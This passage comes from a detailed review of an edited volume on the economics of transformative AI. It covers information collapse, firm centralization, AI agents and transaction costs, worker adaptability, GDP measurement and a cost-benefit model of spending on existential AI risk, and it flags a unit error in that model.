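The volume's other main result about markets builds on a paradox that Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz published in 1980. If share prices reflected everything that anyone could find out about companies, nobody would pay to gather information, and prices would soon have no information to reflect. So prices can't be perfectly informative when information is costly to gather. Stiglitz told Fortune (2026) that his recent work with Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a graduate student, extends this argument to AI.

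In Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2025), *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem*, news producers live on advertising, and so on visits from readers. A share λ of readers' attention goes to AI systems and platforms, which pass on the news without paying for it. With the parameter values that the two economists use for their graphs, the amount of new information produced in each period is

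(1 − λ) × v/c

where v is the value of new information to readers and c is the cost of producing it. The ratio v/c depends on how much society already knows. It is low when people know almost nothing, because reporters need some knowledge to find out more, and low again when people know so much that little is left worth learning. Old news also loses its relevance, at a rate of 75 percent per period in the graphs.

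The stock of information settles where new reporting replaces what goes out of date. With λ at 20 percent, these values give a stock of about 6.2. At 40 percent the stock is 5.0, and at 50 percent it is 3.5. Just above 50 percent, new reporting cannot replace what goes out of date at any level of the stock, so the stock shrinks to zero, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet call an information collapse. They chose the numbers as an illustration, so the 50 percent threshold is not a forecast. The more important result is that losing readers does moderate damage up to a threshold, past which the system suddenly fails.

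AI also spreads existing information more efficiently. This makes it less valuable to get news first but cheaper to gather it, so production could rise or fall. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that the total stock of information may shrink so much that people end up knowing less, even though each person can use a larger share of it. This cannot happen in the example they graph, where the ratio of value to cost (v/c) depends only on the usable stock, which is the total multiplied by efficiency. In that example, a 40 percent gain in efficiency shrinks the total from 6.2 to 5.2 but raises the usable stock from 6.2 to 7.3. The case for alarm therefore rests more on AI taking away the producers' audience than on how well it spreads their information.

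People still have a reason to check the original source because AI makes mistakes, so producers keep some of their readers. More accurate AI would remove that reason. The collapse could happen without transformative AI, if AI summaries become good enough that people stop clicking through.

The model also covers lies, which cost less to produce than truth. With the same parameter values, if half the audience can recognize a lie and a lie costs half as much as a true report, producers publish only the truth. If a lie costs 40 percent as much, 56 percent of new content is false. AI could help producers write lies and help readers detect them, but Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet expect the producers of lies to gain more.

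Li (2025), in *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”*, mainly criticizes the chapter for not estimating the size of the effects it describes. Li asks for a threshold at which the readers that AI takes from producers outweigh the new readers it sends them, and for at least a rough calibration. Li also points out that science depends less on attention than news does, since patents, licenses and grants pay for much of it. The model also leaves out subscriptions and reputation, which would give some producers a reason to keep reporting. λ hurts producers only while the diverted attention earns them nothing. Canada and the European Union already require large platforms to compensate news publishers, and extending such rules to AI would directly weaken the mechanism.

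### Hayek's case for local decisions

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge a planner would need is scattered among millions of people who each know their own circumstances. Prices let these people coordinate without anyone collecting what they know. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) ask whether powerful AI weakens this argument. They start from the idea that decisions belong where the knowledge is, which they call the key principle of organizational design in their conference slides.

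Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict that AI will lead to larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. The manager of one café in a chain, for example, knows when the students come in and which regulars will put up with a slow queue, and much of this she could not write down. Since no contract can cover everything she might do with that knowledge, it makes sense to let her make the decisions, and perhaps to let her own the café so that she profits from learning more. AI can turn her unwritten knowledge into data that headquarters can use without her, and it lets headquarters process data from a thousand cafés at once. If the data are worth more together than apart, headquarters should make the decisions instead. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early evidence largely consistent with their predictions.

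The result depends on which way knowledge flows. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the discussant, Goldfarb, observes that much of a franchise's unwritten knowledge is at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while local staff follow a manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasting that only a chain could previously afford, so the owner would no longer need the chain. Goldfarb also cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it in an innovation challenge. He expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers and phones did, and sees no specific reason in the chapter why it wouldn't.

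Goldfarb has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about socialism and command economies from this model, and those conclusions do seem to go too far. The model is more convincing about who runs a café in a chain than about whether anyone could plan a whole economy. A chain's headquarters still buys and sells at market prices and loses customers if it decides badly, while a planner for a whole economy would have neither market prices nor rivals.

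Brynjolfsson and Hitzig note that centralization can also weaken people's incentives to invest in their own skills. The café manager has the same problem as the newspaper, because she has less reason to learn something if headquarters will copy it. AI may then run short of the local knowledge that made centralization attractive.

### Firms when expertise is cheap

Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, mostly pose research questions rather than solve a new model. They take their explanation of why firms have layers from earlier work by Garicano, the discussant of "Genius on Demand". Experts have limited time, so a firm gives routine problems to junior staff and sends only the hard ones upward. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said in 1924 that he worked "fairly hard, but on exceptions".

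If AI supplies expertise cheaply, firms no longer need to protect their experts' time. In Ide and Talamàs's model, which Garicano also used, autonomous AI raises output more than AI that can only assist, but it favors the most knowledgeable people.

Firms also turn individual skill into something the whole company can use. In 1985 engineers at the Japanese company Matsushita could not get a bread machine to knead properly, so a software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, apprenticed herself to a hotel baker for months and worked out the twisting motion the machine needed. An AI system's know-how can be just as hard to put into words, but copying the model's weights (the numbers set during training) transfers it to another machine at almost no cost. People still can't read that know-how, so Chatterji and colleagues suggest that methods for interpreting AI systems could become as useful to companies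 as Tanaka's apprenticeship was.

Agrawal and colleagues summarize Chatterji and colleagues' chapter as showing that large corporations lose their traditional advantages once any startup can use genius-level AI. The chapter itself is less definite, because although startups have no old workflows to rebuild, incumbents may have better access to compute and closer relationships with the AI companies. If every firm can buy the same intelligence, a firm's own data may set it apart. Chatterji and colleagues limit their analysis to AI that falls short of an all-knowing planner, since such a planner might make firms obsolete. Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the chapter appeared, though it states that OpenAI did not support the work.

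### Agents and the cost of using markets

Ronald Coase asked in 1937 why firms exist if markets coordinate people so well. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find a seller, agree on terms and make sure the seller delivers. When these transaction costs are high, it is cheaper to hire someone and tell them what to do. Firms grow until organizing one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

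AI agents could make using markets much cheaper. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to lower the costs of searching, communicating and contracting. They also expect agents to make new kinds of markets practical by making it easier to find out what people want and who they are. They predict that people will accept somewhat worse choices from an agent than they would make themselves, because using one saves effort.

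Lower transaction costs also create problems. If applying for a job takes no effort, every employer may receive thousands of applications and struggle to find the serious ones. Sellers may also obscure their prices to defeat agents that compare them. In "The Coasean Singularity?", Shahidi and colleagues leave the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. Much depends on whether agents work across platforms or only inside one, since an agent provided by a shopping site is less likely to search other sites. One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, works for Amazon, which has a stake in that question, although the chapter gives only its authors' views.

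Agents also have to act on their users' preferences. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that nobody can fully specify their preferences to a machine, so agents will make mistakes. These mistakes cancel out across the market if they are random and independent and each buyer is small, but not if millions of people use copies of an agent that favors one marketplace. Prices then stop reflecting what people want. Hadfield and Koh also describe a model of matching by Annie Liang in which each person's AI "clone" can search an unlimited population of other clones. When enough traits matter, small errors in the clones add up, and people do better by meeting just two others in person.

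Agents might also learn to keep prices high. In experiments, independent pricing algorithms have learned to charge more than the competitive price, and there is evidence of similar effects in German petrol retailing after stations adopted such software in 2017.

Hadfield and Koh argue more broadly that markets need legal institutions, and that the existing ones were designed for people. A seller must know who is behind an agent and whom to sue. One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that is liable for everything the agent does, but courts are reluctant to hold people liable for what they could not foresee or control. Another is to treat agents like corporations, which can be sued in their own name, but this would work only if the agents held assets that a court could seize. Agents may also need licenses for fields such as law or finance, and records of past conduct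 that they cannot erase. Hadfield and Koh do not choose among these options.

The discussant, Bryan (2025), accepts most of this but expects it to take a long time. *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon* compares agents to the engine and electricity as a farmer might have seen them in 1885. The farmer could foresee driving to market and lighting the kitchen, but the tractor and the electric water pump mattered more. Those needed new implements, larger farms, mechanics and rural power grids, and many of the benefits were still missing thirty years later. Agents also need changes in management, law and custom. Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract that two agents had negotiated and no human could understand. This delay is a bottleneck of the kind Jones describes in research, except that people could remove much of it by changing their own rules.

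### Whether AI concentrates economic power

The chapters partly disagree about concentration because they look at different businesses. Goldfarb points to the millions of small sellers who use Amazon's marketplace and Shopify, an online store service, as a sign that AI could disperse decisions. But those sellers all depend on a few platforms. An economy could have many more small firms while much of its income still went to two or three AI suppliers. Chatterji and colleagues warn that firms could be squeezed between such concentrated suppliers and well-informed customers.

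Among firms that use AI, whether the technology favors large or small ones depends on Coase's comparison of the cost of dealings between firms with the cost of control within them. AI lowers both. Shahidi and colleagues emphasize cheaper dealings between firms, which favor small ones, while Brynjolfsson and Hitzig emphasize cheaper control within firms, which favors large ones. Neither theory establishes which cost will fall further. A calibrated model in Firooz (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, suggests that the effect changes as AI spreads. In the model, once enough firms use AI, smaller adopters enter and take market share from incumbents, and further adoption from today's level would probably reduce concentration. This supports Goldfarb's side, but the model covers AI as firms use it now, not a country of geniuses.

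In the most alarming chapter on concentration among AI suppliers, Athey and Scott Morton assume a monopolist and examine what it would do, but do not explain why there would be one. They acknowledge that open models and fast followers could limit the monopolist's power. With enough competition, the fees in their model fall and the importing country keeps most of the gains.

But competition might be worse for the news. In a footnote, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that a monopoly AI company would leave publishers enough readers to survive, because it would need their reporting later. Competing companies might not, because each would bear only part of the loss if the publishers closed. The competition that protects workers in one chapter could therefore cause the information collapse described in the other, unless AI companies have to pay for the reporting they use.

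## Data, cost-benefit estimates and essays

Of the volume's six remaining chapters, one uses data on workers, one examines national statistics, one calculates what safety is worth, and three are essays. The chapter on workers uses data from the current economy, so it has little bearing on a future in which AI amounts to a "country of geniuses", but it does show which workers would struggle most if AI soon took over office jobs.

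### Exposed workers and their ability to adapt

In *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, Manning and Aguirre (2026) score 356 occupations, which cover 95.9 percent of the US workforce, on two measures. One is AI exposure, roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could greatly speed up. The exposure scores come from a 2024 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who judged which tasks a GPT-4-generation language model could let a worker finish in half the time. A task counts fully if the model alone is enough, and half if the model would also need extra software.

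Adaptive capacity is how well the people in an occupation could find new work and limit their losses if they lost their jobs. It has four components:

- Savings: the median worker's wealth, leaving out equity in homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt.
- Transferable skills: how closely the occupation's skills and activities resemble those of other occupations. Large occupations count for more, as do those that the government expects to grow by 2034.
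- Local opportunities: how densely jobs of all kinds cluster where the occupation's workers live.
- Age: the share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score.

Manning and Aguirre measure how many standard deviations each occupation is from the average on each of the four components, then take the simple average of the four and convert it to a percentile. A score of 75 means the occupation's average worker is better placed than 75 percent of US workers.

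The two measures rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter, 26.5 million have above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million, or 4.2 percent of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. If the measures were unrelated, about 9 million would be. A few of the highly exposed occupations show the contrast:

| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
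| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Office clerks (general) | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

About 86 percent of the 6.1 million workers are women, according to *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The full group's share of local employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

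The editors' introduction, by Agrawal and colleagues, gives 7.2 million instead of 6.1 million. The 7.2 million figure probably comes from Manning and Aguirre's conference draft, which, unlike the January 2026 version, included customer service workers in the vulnerable group. An undated abstract by Manning and Aguirre on the NBER's page for the book gives 3.3 million, from 300 occupations.

The count changes this much partly because some large occupations score just below the cutoff. In the January version, 3.8 million of the 6.1 million people work in three occupations that score 22, 23 or 24, and the bottom quarter ends at 25. If office clerks alone scored four points higher, the total would drop to 3.6 million. The concentration in clerical work is a more reliable finding than any of the totals.

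The correlation is also less reassuring because exposure is most strongly correlated with savings (0.59) and much less with transferable skills (0.23). Many exposed workers could therefore afford a long job search but might not find a new job. Manning and Aguirre concede that there is little evidence that savings lead to better-paid new jobs. They also base the index on past layoffs, when most other employers were still hiring. Under the conference's premise, a web developer's skills might transfer mainly to other jobs that AI could also do, though savings would still help while they lasted.

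### Exposure and actual employment

Papanikolaou's main objection, in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”* (2025), is that exposure is different from displacement. Papanikolaou compares automatic telephone switching, which did everything an operator did, with a tool that files economists' expense reports, which frees them for other work and may even raise demand for them. The effect on workers depends on whether AI affects all of a job's tasks or only a few, which an average exposure score does not show. Manning and Aguirre agree that they are not predicting job losses.

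Exposure does not predict very well who uses AI. In *Beyond Exposure*, Lindenlaub, Oh and colleagues (2026) find that an exposure-only model explains 14 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations. Their index, which considers whether AI has a comparative advantage over the worker, explains almost 60 percent.

In a study of US workers' earnings between 1980 and 2010, Papanikolaou and his coauthors also found that some technologies raised demand for an occupation while lowering the pay of people already in it. New entrants gained, while older workers and those who earned more than their peers lost the most, presumably because their skills were specific to the old way of working.

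*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of US workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread job displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. This gap has widened steadily since August 2025, and experienced workers show no comparable gap. A policy brief from SIEPR, the Stanford institute where the conference met, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the US and the UK.

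The 19 percent figure is relative to less exposed young workers. If their employment had grown by 10 percent, for example, a 19 percent gap would mean that employment of young workers in exposed jobs had fallen by about 11 percent. The gap alone also doesn't prove that AI caused it, since exposed occupations may differ in other ways, such as how much they hired during the pandemic.

Still, the pattern shows a gap in the adaptive capacity index, which counts older workers as vulnerable but doesn't lower the scores of young ones. An employer can shrink a department without displacing anyone by not replacing people who leave. The index measures how well people cope with displacement, so it doesn't account for graduates who are never hired as a result.

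### What GDP misses

Gross domestic product (GDP) adds up what an economy produces, mostly at market prices. Statisticians divide spending by a price index to see whether production has grown. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) argue that this will work poorly for AI, because much of what it does is free, improves quality without changing the price, or removes the need for a transaction.

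One of their examples is medical triage by chatbot. To put numbers on it, suppose 1,000 patients each pay a clinic $100 to find out whether they need treatment. A chatbot then handles 400 of them just as well for $1 each, so spending falls from $100,000 to $60,400. If statisticians treat the chatbot session as the same service at a lower price, the price index falls by about 40 percent and real output is unchanged. If they treat it as a new product, real output falls by about 40 percent, although the patients are as healthy as before and have more money. Total GDP may recover when they spend that money, but the statistics still won't record the improvement in health care.

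Coyle and Poquiz would add surveys of how people spend their time at work and at home, and of which tasks make up each job. They compare AI with the steam engine. If statistics on industries' inputs and outputs had existed then, they would have shown more engines and more cotton cloth but not the move from cottages to factories.

In *Review of “Making AI Count”*, the discussant, Corrado (2025), has more faith in the existing framework, reasoning that if AI cuts an industry's costs, total factor productivity will rise, as it did with earlier technologies. Corrado and coauthors attribute about half of the growth in US labor productivity from 2017 to 2024 to making and using software, and infer that AI has already had a very large effect. That inference is loose because the figure covers all software and, as Corrado points out, the statistics do not separate AI from other software. The statistics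 also still group software publishers with newspaper and book publishers.

Corrado is right about industries whose output is easy to count. In the triage case, however, measured productivity would also be wrong, because it is calculated from measured output. The organizers' definition of transformative AI depends on growth in total factor productivity, so AI could change people's lives a great deal before the official figures showed enough growth to meet that definition.

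### The value of reducing existential risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones uses a standard tool of safety regulation, the value of a statistical life. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a hazard that would kill one of them, together they would pay $10 million to save one life. US agencies use values of about that size. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If spending could remove the risk completely, this would justify spending more than 5 percent of GDP a year for twenty years.

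Jones doesn't expect it to, so the model needs further assumptions:

1. AI poses a one-time extinction risk of 1 percent, ten years from now.
2. A 40-year-old will have 30 years left to live by then instead of 40, so a life is worth $7.5 million. After discounting at 1 percent a year, that is about 122 times annual consumption of $56,000.
3. Money can remove at most half of the risk. Removing that half is worth 0.5% × 122, or about 0.6 years of consumption.
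4. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable risk, and a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left.

With these numbers, Jones's condition for the best share of GDP to spend each year, s, becomes

2^(10s) = 4.2 × (1 − s)²

The left side rises with s because each further reduction in risk costs more than the last. The right side falls because people who have given up more consumption are less willing to give up the next dollar. The two sides meet at about 3.0, when s is 15.8 percent. Ten years of such spending would cut the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Jones then changes one assumption at a time:

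| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
| --- | --- |
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% / 2% | 8.3% / 23.2% |
| One fifth / four fifths of the risk is avoidable | 5.9% / 20.8% |
| A life is worth $5 million / $15 million | 8.3% / 20.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% / 80% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% / 12.5% |
| A future generation as large as today's population also counts | 29.5% |

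Recommended spending rises most when a future generation is counted, which is a moral choice. Among the factual assumptions, the size of the risk affects it most. The risk, the share of it that is avoidable and the value of a life enter the formula only as a product, so halving any of them has the same effect. But estimates of the value of a life differ by a factor of two or three, while estimates of extinction risk differ by factors of hundreds. Jones finds that it is best to spend nothing if the risk is 0.1 percent.

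Jones also tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with risks between 0 and 2 percent. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the combinations and zero in 33 percent. Agrawal and colleagues write that the optimum "likely exceeds 1% of GDP", with a baseline of around 16 percent. But the 65 percent is a share of the combinations Jones chose to try, not the probability that such spending is worthwhile.

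A more serious problem is that the baseline result does not fit its own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of $56,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $88,000. This reduces the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 at $7.5 million per life. The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones measures spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in years of consumption, so the model counts only one of the ten years of spending.

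With both in years, the 4.2 in the condition becomes 0.42, so the first dollar buys 42 cents' worth of safety and the best share to spend at the baseline is zero. Some spending becomes worthwhile once the risk is above about 2.4 percent. A tenfold higher risk would offset the error exactly, so 15.8 percent is the right share for a risk of 10 percent. For a risk of 5 percent, the right share is 8.3 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording, although the survey did not limit the risk to the next decade. Jones's conclusion holds for people who accept those estimates, but not at the chapter's own "conservative" risk of 1 percent.

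Even with a result of zero, some safety work could still be worth the money. If half of a 1 percent risk is avoidable, removing that half would be worth about $34,000 per American, or $11.5 trillion in total. A program that removed one hundredth of that half would be worth $115 billion. On Jones's curve such a program would cost about $280 billion, but Jones assumed the curve and has no data on what safety research achieves. If the first good programs cost a few billion dollars, their benefits would easily exceed their cost.

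In *Existential AI risk*, the discussant, Chevalier (2025), accepts the case for significant spending but doubts that governments value extinction as the sum of individual deaths. Chevalier looks at defense against asteroids. By a generous estimate, the United States spent $3 billion to lower the ten-year risk of an asteroid wiping out its population by 0.0012 percentage points. That is about 4,000 expected lives at roughly $0.75 million each, a tenth of the value Jones uses. Chevalier assumes that further spending would have worked equally well, so a government that valued lives at $7.5 million would have spent more. Without that assumption, the low cost per life could just mean that the program was a bargain.

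One possible reason is that a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone, so other countries can let it pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and other countries spend almost nothing. Chevalier expects AI to be harder still, because if one country slowed its AI development for safety, others might speed up to take the profits. Jones leaves this problem out by treating the whole population as a single person making one decision, though the benchmark could still be right as a standard for what governments should do.

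### Essays on purpose, choice and science

The three essays propose ideas but do not test them. Stevenson (2025) considers how people would get income and find purpose if machines did most of the valuable work. She draws a parallel with women who found purpose outside the home after machines took over much of the housework. Agrawal and colleagues describe three phases, in which jobs change, then the economy reorganizes, and finally people have to rethink what their lives are about.

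The parallel is more encouraging about purpose than about income. Many of those women moved into paid jobs, which gave them money and status as well as something to do. People who lost paid work to AI would have no such sector to move into. Even if total wages held up, as Restrepo's model predicts, nearly all the new income would go to the owners of compute. Researchers could test the claim about purpose by studying people who already have an income without a job, such as early retirees.

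Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and two coauthors ask whether algorithms could help people make the choices they would endorse on reflection. They borrow the term "reflective equilibrium" from philosophy, where it means that a person's principles and particular judgments fit together after careful thought. An algorithm might point out someone's habitual mistakes, search for options, show where each would lead and help the person follow through. A saver who keeps withdrawing money early from a retirement account could learn what prompts this and decide what to do about it. Ludwig and colleagues call this first-person paternalism because the saver, not a regulator, sets the goals.

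It is hard to tell a considered preference from one that the algorithm has encouraged. A bank that supplied the saver's algorithm would have its own view of where the money should go. An experiment could check whether people still endorse their choices a year later, but they would also endorse choices that a sufficiently persuasive algorithm had encouraged.

In the essay on science, Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan argue that algorithms can make the informal part of research explicit. Scientists usually get their hypotheses from hunches, and few can say where the hunches came from. An algorithm can find a pattern in data and turn it into a hypothesis that others can examine and test. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that this could speed up discovery in ways that Benjamin Jones's analysis of bottlenecks might not fully capture, but it seems to fit that analysis quite well. Coming up with hypotheses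 is one of the research tasks that people still do, and handing it to machines would raise the limit on progress. If testing stayed as slow as it is now, many fields would mostly get a longer list of hypotheses waiting for an experiment.
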